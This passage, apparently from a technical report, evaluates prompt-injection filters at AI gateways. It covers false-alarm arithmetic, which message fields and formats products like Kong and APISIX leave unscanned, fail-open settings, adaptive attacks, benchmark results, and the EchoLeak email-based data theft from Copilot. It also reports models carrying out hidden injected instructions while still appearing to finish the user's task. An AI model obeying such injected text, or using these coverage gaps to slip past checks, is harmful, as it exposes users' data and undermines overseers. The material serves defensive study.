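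These percentages come from texts chosen to be difficult, and a filter will flag a much smaller share of a whole company's traffic. But the errors fall mostly on particular people. In another part of the benchmark, the word-counting classifier flagged 25% of texts from the European Court of Human Rights and no medical texts. At a company with such a filter, the legal department might find its assistant almost unusable while the company-wide false-positive rate looked fine. Security staff and the developers who write system prompts would have the same problem.

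A flag on a harmless text is not always clearly an error. Waibl and colleagues wrapped innocent requests in the style of jailbreaks. Lakera Guard flagged 82% of the harmless prompts in their jailbreak tests, and PIGuard flagged 59%. The researchers count these as false positives because the request inside is innocent, but a security team might well want to know about anyone who sends such prompts.

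### Time and cost

Delay depends mostly on the method, the hardware and the length of the text. Pattern matching takes under a millisecond. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 took about 30 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor. PIGuard was as fast on most texts, but its average rose to 1.1 seconds on a collection of long jailbreak prompts, which accounts for its 0.21 seconds in the table. Lakera Guard's 0.21 seconds includes network time to its servers, while the figures for locally run classifiers do not include network time. General models used as judges took roughly 0.4 to 2.5 seconds.

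Traefik quotes minimum times of 30 milliseconds for an Nvidia service that detects jailbreaks and 200 for one that checks for harmful content. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 took an average of 49 milliseconds, but at least 324 for the slowest 5% of texts. The time also depends on the software that runs the model. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds in one configuration and 32.75 in another, for the same model. PayPal's gateway adds only a few milliseconds, so a classifier could easily be the slowest policy in the chain, and a general model used as a judge almost certainly would be.

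Prices also vary widely. Waibl and colleagues paid about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts for GPT-5.2 and $0.07 for PIGuard on rented hardware. At a million requests a day, GPT-5.2 would cost about $1,050 a day and PIGuard about $66, if the requests are as long as the test prompts. A judge can also cost less than PIGuard. Ministral 3B, a small general model, cost $0.04 per 1,000 prompts, caught about 61% of the injections and flagged about 13% of the harmless texts.

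Wang and colleagues, who tested eight defences of several kinds, found none that was at once trustworthy, fast and harmless to the assistant's usefulness.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a gateway handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter detects 90% of the hostile requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 90 hostile requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

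- The filter flags 90% of the 100 hostile requests, which is 90.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999.
- Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are real, or 0.9%.

A security analyst would have to review about 112 alerts to find one attack. If the gateway blocked every flagged request, almost 10,000 legitimate requests would fail each day. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks to only 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, reducing false alerts to about 1,000 and raising that share to about 8%. For half the alerts to be real, the filter could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

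None of the detectors in the table has been shown to have a rate that low. If the company's traffic resembled the test collections, PIGuard's 0.3% rate would produce about 3,000 false alerts a day, and Lakera Guard's 14.4% rate about 144,000.

This result depends on the assumed figure of 100 attacks. If 10,000 of the million requests were hostile, as might happen to a public chatbot during an attack campaign, almost half the alerts would be real even at a 1% false-positive rate. A filter and threshold that suit that chatbot could therefore produce too many false alerts on an internal assistant.

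The calculation gives an average, but in practice false alerts come in clusters. If a sentence in an application's standard template triggers the filter, it may flag every request from that application. In a long chat, one harmless paragraph can trigger the filter again on every later turn.

### Long documents

Suppose the gateway splits a long document into 20 pieces, checks each one, and flags the document if any piece is flagged. The false-positive rate for a single piece is 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 harmless pieces pass is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The gateway therefore wrongly flags about 18% of harmless 20-piece documents, although the filter's data sheet lists a false-positive rate of 1%.

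In reality, the pieces of one document are alike, so the errors cluster. A security manual may trigger the filter in twelve places and a price list in none. As a result, fewer than 18% of documents are affected. The lowest possible share is 1%, which would require the filter to flag either every piece of a document or none. Most price lists would then pass, but the manual would fail every time it was sent.

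Checking a long text in one go isn't necessarily better than checking it in parts. *PIShield* (2025), which introduces its own detector, reports extremely high false-positive rates for several existing detectors on collections of long texts.

### Repeated attempts

The third calculation gives an attacker's chance of getting past the filter with repeated attempts. Suppose that the filter catches each attempt with a probability of 95%, and that the attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that the filter catches all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%. An attempt that gets through may still fail to influence the model.

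Treating attempts as independent is again a simplification, and it can be wrong in either direction. If the attacker sends the same text 50 times, a pattern filter or a classifier will return the same result each time, so the 50 copies count as one attempt. Slight variations on one idea probably don't count as many more.

An attacker who learns from each rejection does better than the calculation suggests. In Munirathinam's tests, the word-alignment detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 adapted with knowledge of how it works. Twenty is a small sample, but Munirathinam cites two larger studies with similar results. In one, adaptive attacks on eight published defences against indirect injection succeeded more than half the time. The other reports success rates above 90% against twelve defences. A 95% detection rate measured on a fixed collection of attacks is therefore a poor guide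 to how a filter will perform against someone trying to defeat it in particular.

The usual remedy for missed attacks is to combine filters. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but two classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks and may together still miss close to 10%. Filters that use different methods are more likely to catch attacks that the others miss. In a further test by Munirathinam, 20 attacks adapted to a detector of abrupt changes in writing style all got past it, but the full set of filters caught all 20. Without the trained classifier, the set caught 14. Those attacks targeted only one filter, so the test doesn't show how the set would perform against someone trying to evade all of them. Combining filters also adds false alarms, because if any filter can block a request, every harmless text that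 any of them flags is blocked.

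## Which parts of the traffic does the filter read?

An injection filter can only detect attacks in the text it receives, and it rarely receives the whole request. The gateway parses the request body, selects certain fields and passes their text to the filter. If the filter finds no attack, the model receives everything, including the parts the filter never read. A detection rate therefore applies only to the selected text. If a filter catches 90% of the attacks it reads, but 60% of attacks arrive in parts it doesn't read, it catches 36% of all attacks.

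### How the gateway extracts the text

A request body is a set of named fields, some of which contain lists of further fields. To extract the text, a gateway typically identifies the format, picks messages by role and position, and joins their text into a single string for the filter.

The location of the text depends on the API format. OpenAI's Chat Completions format puts the developer's instructions in one message in a list. Its newer Responses format puts them in an "instructions" field and the user's text in an "input" field. Anthropic's format puts the instructions in a "system" field outside the list of messages. An extractor written for one format will look in the wrong place in another.

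According to Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy*, the pattern-based guard reads only the content of chat messages. It ignores the other parameters in the request body, including the list of tools the model may call and their descriptions. The model reads these descriptions, so a hostile one from an outside tool supplier would reach the model unchecked by the guard.

The way a filter joins messages can also affect whether a pattern matches. Kong's guards used to add a blank line after the last message, so a pattern meant to match the end of the text never matched. Kong lists a fix in version 2.3.0 of its AI Gateway and warns that the fix can break patterns administrators wrote to fit the blank line. A deny pattern like this would stop blocking text it used to block.

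### Roles and earlier messages

By default, Apache APISIX's prompt guard checks only the last message in a request, and only if that message's role is "user". API7's *AI Prompt Guard Configuration*, which covers the same policy, adds that the guard doesn't search backward for an earlier user message. If the last message is a tool result, the guard checks nothing. One optional setting extends the check to all roles, and another extends it to the whole conversation.

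Apache APISIX demonstrates this with a deny pattern for phone numbers. A request succeeds when the phone number is in the system message or the second-to-last message. With both settings on, the gateway rejects the request in either case.

By default, Kong's prompt guard reads every user message in the conversation but no messages from other roles. An administrator can restrict it to the latest user message with the setting "allow_all_conversation_history". According to the parameter list Kong published for an earlier version, turning this setting on makes the guard ignore earlier messages. The name is misleading, because an administrator could turn it on expecting the guard to check the whole conversation.

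The table applies these settings to the supplier's invoice, which could reach the gateway in several ways.

| Where the invoice is | Kong prompt guard, default | APISIX prompt guard, default | APISIX, both settings on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the latest user message, below the question | Read | Read | Read |
| In an earlier user message | Read | Not read | Read |
| In a tool result | Not read | Not read | Read |
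| In the system message | Not read | Not read | Read |
| In an image of the page | Not read | Not read | Not read |

Neither default covers tool results, and the invoice would normally arrive in one if the assistant opened the file itself. Turning on only the all-roles setting in APISIX helps when the request ends with a single tool result. If the assistant opened three files in one step, the request may end with three tool messages, and the guard would read only the third.

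Skipping earlier messages matters less if the guard checked each one when it was the latest. If the employee pasted in the invoice with the first question, the guard read it then. But the guard can miss text when an application adds several messages at once, imports an old conversation or builds a summary of earlier turns. Checking only the latest message also misses an attack spread over several messages, each harmless on its own.

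Scanning more text produces more false alarms, so vendors have a reason to limit what the filter reads. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, began scanning the separate system field in Anthropic-format requests in version 1.103.0. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* warns that Claude Desktop sends a long system prompt with every request, and that a strict filter can block those requests even when the user's own text is harmless. Administrators can exclude system messages, tool results or both from the scan.

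A system message usually contains only the developer's own text, so excluding it adds little risk unless the application also puts retrieved passages there. Excluding tool results is much riskier, because the filter then misses much of the outside text in which an indirect injection could arrive. Both settings have no effect in several guardrail integrations. They also generally don't apply to requests in the Responses format, although the Lakera integration applies the system-message setting there.

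### Long requests, images and files

Products treat oversized requests in different ways, and the difference matters for long documents:

- APISIX's prompt guard rejects any body over 64 MiB, which is far larger than an ordinary text request.
- The older Kong parameter list gives a default limit of 8,192 bytes on the body that the guard can inspect. That is only about 1,300 words of English, so a long contract would exceed it. Administrators should check the limit in their own version and test what happens above it.
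- In NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, part of the documentation for a guardrail toolkit, a prompt has a default limit of 16,000 characters. The software removes older turns from the conversation until the prompt fits. A judge model would then classify the recent turns without the earlier one that contained the invoice.
- A prompt-cleaning plugin from ai-mpathyminds, a small project, scans only the first part of an oversized body and forwards the request anyway.

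Rejecting the request is the most secure option, but it makes the assistant unusable for long documents. Scanning only part of the text is the riskiest, because an instruction near the end of a long document reaches the model unscanned, and the administrator's log still records the request as having passed the filter.

Images are a larger gap. Kong's *AI Lakera Guard Policy* specifies that when a request contains both text and images, the gateway inspects only the text. If an employee sends a photo of a paper invoice with a question about it, the filter receives only the question, but a model that can read images will also read any instruction printed on the invoice. Closing this gap requires either a filter that accepts images or a step that converts the image to text before the filter runs.

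A PDF attachment can have the same effect. If the application extracts the text, the filter can read it. But some provider APIs accept the file itself, or an identifier for a file that the application uploaded earlier. If the application sends an identifier, the request doesn't contain the document, and the provider retrieves it after the request has left the gateway.

### When the gateway misreads a format

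Even when an administrator chooses the right settings, the filter can fail to read some traffic because of bugs in the extraction software. Kong's 2026 release notes list several.

In Kong's outside-service guardrails, the "text_source" setting determines which text the gateway sends for a verdict. The value "concatenate_all_content" covers the whole conversation, while "last_message" covers only the latest message. A setup guide from Fiddler, which sells an outside guardrail service, uses the wider value. Kong reports in its notes that its guardrail plugins did not apply this setting correctly, but it doesn't specify there whether they read too much or too little. A company that had chosen the wider value therefore can't assume that the whole conversation was checked.

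According to the same release notes, guardrail plugins failed to extract prompt text labelled "input_text", the content type for user text in OpenAI's Responses format. Kong fixed both faults on 6 August for version 3.14, on 20 August for version 3.15 and on 15 September in version 3.16. Earlier releases of these versions still have both faults.

Kong also reports that its redaction policy, the AI PII Sanitizer, didn't recognise the "input" field of the Responses format or extract chat requests and responses in the format of Cohere, another model provider. Personal data in Cohere-format traffic therefore passed through unredacted until mid-September. Two weeks later, version 2.2.0 of the AI Gateway fixed a related fault that made the sanitizer fail on Cohere requests combining text with images.

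Faults of this kind also occur with older formats. Kong notes that until version 3.8, released in September 2024, its prompt guard could wrongly select the first user message instead of the last. In a long conversation, it would have checked the opening question on every turn and none of the later messages.

Each message format needs its own parser, and providers keep adding formats. When a parser misses a field, the filter receives empty or incomplete text, detects nothing wrong and lets the request through. Users get their answers and the gateway reports no error. The sanitizer also had a fault that returned a 500 error for some Claude models on Google's cloud. This fault was less dangerous because the requests visibly failed, which gave somebody a reason to investigate.

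Kong's record looks poor partly because Kong publishes detailed release notes. A vendor that reports no extraction faults may have fewer, or may not have found or disclosed them.

Some gateways have a setting for requests that the guard can't interpret. APISIX and API7 default to "skip", which forwards the request unchecked. "Warn" also forwards it but writes a log entry, and "error" rejects it. Kong's version 2.2.0 introduced a passthrough route, which forwards the application's request body to the provider unchanged. Kong's Lakera policy inspects only the formats it supports, so a company should test whether any of its guards can read requests on such a route.

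Administrators can test which parts of the traffic the filter reads without writing an attack. They can add a made-up word to the deny list, then send it in every role, field and format that the company's applications use. If a request succeeds, the filter missed the part containing the word. A hosted classifier may not accept custom patterns, but its log can help show which requests it inspected. Kong's Lakera policy records an identifier for each inspected request, so a request without one probably skipped inspection. The identifier doesn't show which fields Lakera received.

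Tests of this kind can also reveal problems beyond extraction. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* lists the fields that LiteLLM's developers tested with version 1.110.3. According to the documentation, the gateway includes the "instructions" field in the text it prepares for Lakera, but in the test, a request with flagged text only in that field still reached the model provider. A vendor's statement that its gateway inspects a field is therefore weaker evidence than a test in which the gateway blocked something there.

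### When the guardrail service is slow or down

A filter that calls an outside service sometimes gets no verdict, because the service is down, takes too long or returns an unreadable reply. If the gateway fails open, it forwards the request unchecked. Traefik's parallel guards fail closed, which means they refuse the request.

Apache APISIX's policy for Lakera fails closed by default, so the gateway blocks a request if Lakera doesn't answer within five seconds. A separate setting covers requests that the gateway doesn't recognise as AI traffic. This setting fails open by default, so those requests pass unchecked even when Lakera is working.

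In the policy's log-only mode, the gateway forwards requests that Lakera flags, but it still blocks requests when it can't reach Lakera. If a company uses this mode to try out the filter without affecting traffic, the gateway can therefore block all of that traffic during an outage, unless the administrator also sets the policy to fail open.

Other products have different settings for filter failures. Hadrian, an experimental gateway, has one setting for timeouts and another for errors, and the sample configuration in its *Guardrails* documentation blocks the request in both cases. Kong's Lakera policy has a "stop_on_error" setting, and a sample configuration from Pulumi, which makes deployment software, turns it on.

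A third option is to fall back on a weaker check. The guardrail proxy documented by Cisco AI Defense can run a judge model alongside local pattern rules and rely on the rules alone if the judge fails. Traffic keeps moving with some protection, although the patterns will miss many reworded attacks that the judge might have caught. Cisco AI Defense lists the proxy's default mode as "observe", which records an alert where it would otherwise block, so the filter blocks nothing until the company changes that setting.

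Failing closed makes every assistant depend on the guardrail service. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a gateway needs verdicts from three such services and their outages are independent, its assistants are unavailable for just over two hours a month. If the gateway fails open instead, the assistants stay available, but their traffic goes unfiltered for the same length of time.

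Equal periods can carry different risks because failures aren't always random. Long texts take longer to classify, so they are more likely to time out, and long documents from outsiders are what an injection filter most needs to check. An attacker may also be able to cause timeouts on purpose. Failing closed makes sense for assistants that can send email, make payments or change records. For an assistant that only drafts text for its own user, a company could reasonably accept some unfiltered requests, as long as the gateway logs them and alerts someone when their number rises.

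### Traffic the gateway never receives

A gateway can filter only the requests that pass through it. A developer with a personal provider account can call the model directly, and an employee can paste the invoice into a public chatbot. Keeping the vendors' keys in the gateway, as PayPal does, prevents applications from using the company's accounts directly. To stop people from using other accounts, the company also has to block connections to model providers at the network level.

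Tools that run inside the provider's service are harder to deal with, because the company may have approved them. When the application runs a tool, the result passes through the gateway in the next request, and a filter can read it if it is set to include tool results. When the provider runs the tool, the model can fetch a web page and use the text in its answer without the page passing through the gateway, which receives the original question and then the finished answer.

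A gateway can account for tool calls without having filtered their content. According to Kong's 2.3.0 release notes, its gateway can charge for each web search, web fetch, file search and remote tool call that the provider reports. A log may therefore show that the model fetched four web pages, although the input filter received only the employee's question.

Hosted retrieval has the same problem. Suppose the accounts department uploads its invoices to a provider's file store, and an employee asks the assistant to summarise the latest one. The provider finds the invoice and adds its text to the model's input, including an instruction hidden in it. The gateway's input filter reads only the employee's harmless request, so no setting on it would catch the instruction. The company could check the invoices before uploading them, or run the search in its own application so that the results pass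 through the gateway.

Direct connections between assistants and tools need a separate check too. Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a gateway may carry this traffic as well as requests to models. A filter on the model requests may not read the other traffic. LiteLLM's tested coverage for Lakera, for example, doesn't include MCP tool calls or messages between agents.

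## Why do instructions hidden in documents and data get past the filter?

An injection filter can scan all of a hostile document and still let it through for several reasons. Sometimes the application has merged the document with the user's question, so the filter can't separate the user's instructions from the document's. Ordinary documents also contain instructions, and whether one is hostile depends on what the user asked for. A short hostile passage may barely change the score of a long text. Many detectors were also trained on attacks typed into chatbots, which look different from invoices, web pages and program output. More than one of these causes can affect the same document, and each needs a different remedy.

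### The filter can't tell who wrote an instruction

Suppose the accounts assistant can send email, and the filter checks a sentence that asks the model to forward a summary to an outside address. The sentence is an ordinary request if the employee typed it, but an attack if the supplier hid it in the invoice. Because the wording can be identical in both cases, the filter can't tell them apart without knowing where the sentence came from.

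In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) divide a model's input into segments, label each one trusted or untrusted, and define an attack as any instruction from an untrusted segment. This definition works only if somebody supplies the labels, and an application discards them when it pastes an invoice below an employee's question. A gateway can also lose labels that the application kept, because it often joins several messages into one string before passing them to the filter.

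Without labels, the filter has to treat a sentence the same way wherever it came from. Blocking every request to forward a summary would stop employees from making such requests, but allowing them lets the supplier's hidden request through. The filter can safely block only text that would be hostile from anyone, such as an open attempt to override the developer's instructions. Consistent with this, Munirathinam's patterns caught most open overrides but fewer than half of the subtle indirect attacks.

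### Ordinary documents contain instructions

Most business documents contain instructions. A legitimate invoice might include instructions to pay within 30 days, quote a reference number and send confirmation to a particular address. A detector that looks for instructions tends to flag such passages, even if the model would never act on them. Kang and colleagues give the example of an email in which a professor explains how to submit homework.

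Rejecting every instruction in outside text would also stop legitimate work. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to change a password. The service emails a verification code, and the assistant has to read the email and enter the code. In another case, a user asks the assistant to open a course for enrolment, and the course software replies that the assistant must publish the syllabus first.

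Dhouib and colleagues ran seven tasks of this kind, with no attacks in them, on Google's Gemma model. The original model completed all seven, as did a version trained with RAISED, the paper's own method. A version trained on fixed examples of resisting injections completed none, and one trained with SecAlign++, another defensive method, completed three. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the failure, so the results don't show how common it is. The experiment tested models rather than filters, but a filter that removed the email or the software's reply would stop the same tasks.

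Whether an instruction is hostile depends on the user's task. If an employee asks an assistant only to summarize an invoice, the assistant shouldn't act on anything in it. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the payment deadline and account number become relevant, but a request in the invoice for the company's customer list is still out of place. A classifier that receives only the invoice can't make this distinction.

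Kang and colleagues argue that a model can securely follow instructions in a document only if the user has marked that document as trusted. The rule is clear, but an employee would have to vouch for a PDF whose hidden text they can't see.

Giving the filter the user's task would help, but it wouldn't prevent every mistake. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with hostile instructions hidden in files, file names, configuration settings and program output. GPT-5 had the user's task in every run, yet 26.3% of the attacks on it succeeded. It often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the requested work. It also completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user could easily receive good work and no sign of an attack. A model that judges incoming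 text for the gateway could also mistake an injected instruction for a necessary step.

### A short passage in a long document

A 30-word instruction makes up 1% of a 3,000-word contract. A filter that gives the whole contract a single score has to flag it because of that 1%. A classifier can learn to do this from suitable examples, but similarity filters, as noted earlier, handle long texts badly.

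Splitting the contract into pieces, known as chunking, makes the instruction easier to detect. In a 300-word piece, the same 30 words make up 10% of the text. However, a boundary may split the instruction into two fragments that each look harmless.

Overlapping the pieces reduces this problem. If each piece contains w words and a new piece starts every s words, any passage of up to w − s words fits completely inside at least one piece. For example, 300-word pieces that start every 200 words keep any passage of up to 100 words whole. The filter then checks about 50% more pieces than it would without overlap, and every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier calculation for long documents.

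Overlap between pieces doesn't help when the meaning depends on text several pages away. Splitting a document can also make a harmless passage look hostile. A security manual may quote an attack and introduce it as an example. If the introduction falls into an earlier piece, the filter receives the quotation without the explanation.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a tool that scores individual tokens instead of whole texts. It uses the target model's attention values, which measure how much each token in an answer draws on each token in the input. Rennervate estimates whether each input token belongs to an injected instruction, averages that estimate with those of its neighbours, and reports an attack if it finds a long enough run of suspicious tokens. A long harmless text around the run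 shouldn't dilute the result as it would dilute a single score for the whole document. The tool can also delete the suspicious run and keep the rest of the document. But it needs access to the model's internals, which providers of hosted models generally don't offer to a gateway.

Hidden instructions can also be too short for some detectors to analyze. Munirathinam's style detector ignores short inputs because it needs enough text to compare. An instruction in a file name, one of the places Nguyen and colleagues used, gives such a detector almost no text to compare.

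### Detectors meet unfamiliar material

Zhong and colleagues argue that common classifiers depend too much on the wording of known attacks. An injected instruction need not use that wording or even sound malicious, because it only has to make the model do something that the user didn't request.

Dhouib and colleagues report results from InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases in which the attack arrives in a tool result. The base version contains only the attacker's instruction, while the enhanced version adds stock wording intended to make the model obey. On Nvidia's Nemotron model, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate of the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of the base attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%. A buyer who tested the filter only on the enhanced attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection against the base attacks.

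Munirathinam found a similar problem with business documents. The test used 50 documents generated from templates, 30 of which contained reworded injections. The style detector had scored an F1 of 1 on Munirathinam's earlier synthetic test, but it scored 0 on the new documents. Combined with the word-alignment detector and the written patterns, it caught 22 of the 30 attacks. The combined F1 was 0.815, which implies about two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but the style detector's results show that a detector can do well on one kind of document and fail on another.

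Retraining on suitable examples can restore much of the lost accuracy, as it did for PIGuard. A company would need labelled attacks and harmless examples that resemble its own documents, and new ones when its applications began to process different material. Even a well-trained classifier would need the user's task as input to judge some instructions.

### Existing detectors on tool results

Several research teams have tested detectors that scan each tool result before the model receives it. Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant handles email, banking, travel and chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. Researchers report the attack success rate together with utility, the share of user tasks the assistant completes. They measure utility with and without attacks, because a filter could achieve a very low attack success rate by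 preventing the assistant from doing anything.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested an injection detector with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The detector reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%. But when there were no attacks, it also reduced the share of tasks the assistant completed from 83.0% to 41.5%. On τ-bench, a benchmark of longer conversational tasks, the detector stopped every attack, but task completion without attacks fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

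Prompt Guard 2 produced far fewer false alarms and missed more attacks. Dhouib and colleagues ran the 86-million-parameter version on each tool result and replaced any flagged result with a note that the software had omitted it. With Gemma on AgentDojo, the assistant completed 84.5% of its tasks when there were no attacks, the same share as without the filter. In this test, the filter reduced utility only under attack, because removing a hostile tool result also removed the information that the user needed.

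The filter did less well on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which outside text also contains helpful instructions. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 53.4% to 37.9%, but utility under attack fell from 55.5% to 34.1%.

Zhong and colleagues describe this loss as a denial of service. A detector that only accepts or rejects a document can't give the assistant a clean copy, so an outsider who triggers the filter can prevent the assistant from using that document. Rejecting the whole request at the gateway would do more damage, because the request may also contain an hour of conversation and several harmless tool results. If the user retries, the application will usually send the hostile result again.

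General safety models also gave limited protection in INFUSE. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, each with 8 billion parameters, to check material that contained injections before the assistant read it. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 58.2% to 44.0% with Llama Guard and to 43.8% with Qwen Guard. The researchers had chosen tasks on which attacks often succeeded, so 58.2% is far above the benchmark's overall average of 19.6%. Both guards were designed to classify unsafe conversations, so these results are weak evidence against dedicated injection filters. But a company whose gateway can call a general safety model shouldn't assume that the model will catch injections.

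### Detectors built for tool results

A filter can preserve more useful work by removing only the attack from a tool result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this approach with the Sanitizer, which prompts a language model with the user's task and the tool result to rewrite the result without any suspected injection. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, none of the attacks succeeded. Utility under attack rose from 50.0% to 69.2%, but utility without attacks fell from 83.0% to 74.1%.

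The researchers examined nine tasks on which the Sanitizer repeatedly reduced utility. They attributed two failures to missing information and seven to mistakes by the assistant. With the rewriting step, the complete system produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended assistant but used about half as many input tokens. Each rewrite also sends potentially private data to a model that may run at another company.

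*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that extracts only the data the assistant needs from a tool's result. Suppose the assistant needs a supplier's email address, but the contact database also returns a phone number, a description and free-text comments. Before the assistant calls the database, the defence asks the model what data it expects and in what format. It then extracts an email address from the result and discards the comments, which could contain an injection.

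This doesn't work when the user wants a summary of an entire email, because the assistant needs the full text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second check. They show the text to the model and, if it tries to call a tool, ask it to remove the passage that triggered the call.

With gpt-oss-120b on AgentDojo, the combined method reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 26.5% to 0.5%. Utility without attacks fell from 61.9% to 48.5%. The drop was much larger with Qwen3-32B, from 83.5% to 45.4%. According to the researchers, the additional processing led this model to make more mistakes, including removing essential data it mistook for a trigger.

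Kang and colleagues' system, IntentGuard, tries to determine which instructions a reasoning model plans to follow by making it list them before it answers. The system then searches the input for matching text. If an instruction came from an untrusted segment, IntentGuard either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again. The professor's homework instructions would trigger an alert only if the model planned to follow them.

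With Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo, IntentGuard reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 46.8% to 4.3%. It raised no false alarms in the tests without attacks and left utility unchanged at 77.3%. Its weakness is that the model may follow instructions it has not listed. In a separate analysis under a stronger attack, this happened with 10.9% of all the instructions examined.

The table compares results with and without each defence. All the results come from AgentDojo, but the models and some of the attacks differ, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same team.

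| Test | Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | Injection detector | 57.7% → 8.0% | 83.0% → 41.5% | 50.0% → 21.1% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | Sanitizer | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 69.2% |
| Dhouib and colleagues, Gemma | Prompt Guard 2 | 39.5% → 16.1% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 64.0% → 42.9% |
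| Yu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Protect AI classifier | 26.5% → 4.1% | 61.9% → 39.2% | 56.3% → 31.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Parsing and tool-call check | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% | 56.3% → 52.4% |
| Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | IntentGuard | 46.8% → 4.3% | 77.3% → 77.3% | 51.5% → 71.6% |

All three classifiers in the table reduced utility under attack because they rejected material that the assistant needed. The Sanitizer and IntentGuard raised utility by removing only the suspicious passages. Parsing lowered utility slightly, but much less than the Protect AI classifier in the same test.

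A gateway could run something like the Sanitizer fairly easily, since a request often contains both the user's question and the tool result. Parsing fits better in the application, which knows when the assistant is about to call a tool. IntentGuard needs labelled input and control over the model's reasoning, so a gateway in front of a hosted model may not be able to use it.

### Flawed tests and adaptive attackers

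Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attack overwrites information the user needs, such as the amounts on a bill the assistant has to pay, so the assistant fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Other tasks have overly strict success checks. For example, an assistant fails if it sends the correct message to the right person but also sends a second message. After the researchers corrected such faults, GPT-4o's utility under one type of attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2% with no defence.

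They found a larger problem in Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to the set chosen for each part of a task, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, again with no defence. The benchmark also gives a full utility score to a model that calls every legitimate tool, whether or not it completes the task sensibly. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so it can't show whether a filter has made an assistant useless.

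The paper's abstract overstates its results. It claims "perfect security" across four benchmarks, but 16.3% of attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded with the Sanitizer in place. The paper attributes this to the benchmark counting some harmless tool calls as attacks. That explanation is plausible, but a benchmark with that fault can't establish perfect security.

INFUSE's main results rely on GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an attack succeeded. In a sample that human reviewers also checked, GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs that the reviewers considered compromised. The sample included many cases chosen for their difficulty, so this error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but some of the reported attack success rates may be too low.

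An attack's success also depends on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple command-line assistant and repeated them in two commercial coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 succeeded again. The choice of model can make a similar difference. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, the undefended Qwen3.8-27B followed 5.8% of the AgentDojo attacks, compared with 39.5% for Gemma. A company therefore can't apply a benchmark's attack success rate directly to its own assistant.

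Attacks adapted to a specific defence succeed more often than the fixed attacks in most benchmarks. On AgentDojo's chat tasks, a series of attacks that ended with adaptive ones raised the attack success rate against the Sanitizer from 0% to 30%. The same series raised it from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections. The strongest adaptive attack on IntentGuard succeeded in only 9.2% of cases, but the team that built the defence also designed the attack. Dhouib and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 only against fixed attacks, so their results don't show how well it would stop an attacker who knows which filter the company uses.

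### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory on CVE-2025-32711, an AI command injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for email, documents and other office work. An unauthorised attacker could use it to disclose information over a network. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the vulnerability and named it EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes in detail how an outsider could steal internal information by sending an employee a single email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to click a link or open an attachment. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering one of the employee's questions, the instructions could make it send the information to the attacker. Dhouib and colleagues cite the case as evidence that indirect injection is a threat in real products as well as in benchmarks.

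Microsoft had deployed a classifier to detect this type of attack, but Reddy and Gujral report that the email got past it and that the attack also bypassed later controls meant to stop data from leaving. Microsoft reported no harm to customers and fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so they didn't have to install an update.

One successful demonstration can't show how often the classifier failed. But Microsoft controlled the whole application and could tell an outsider's email from the employee's question. A gateway that receives the email and the question as one message has to make the same decision with less information.

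### Marking untrusted text for separate scanning

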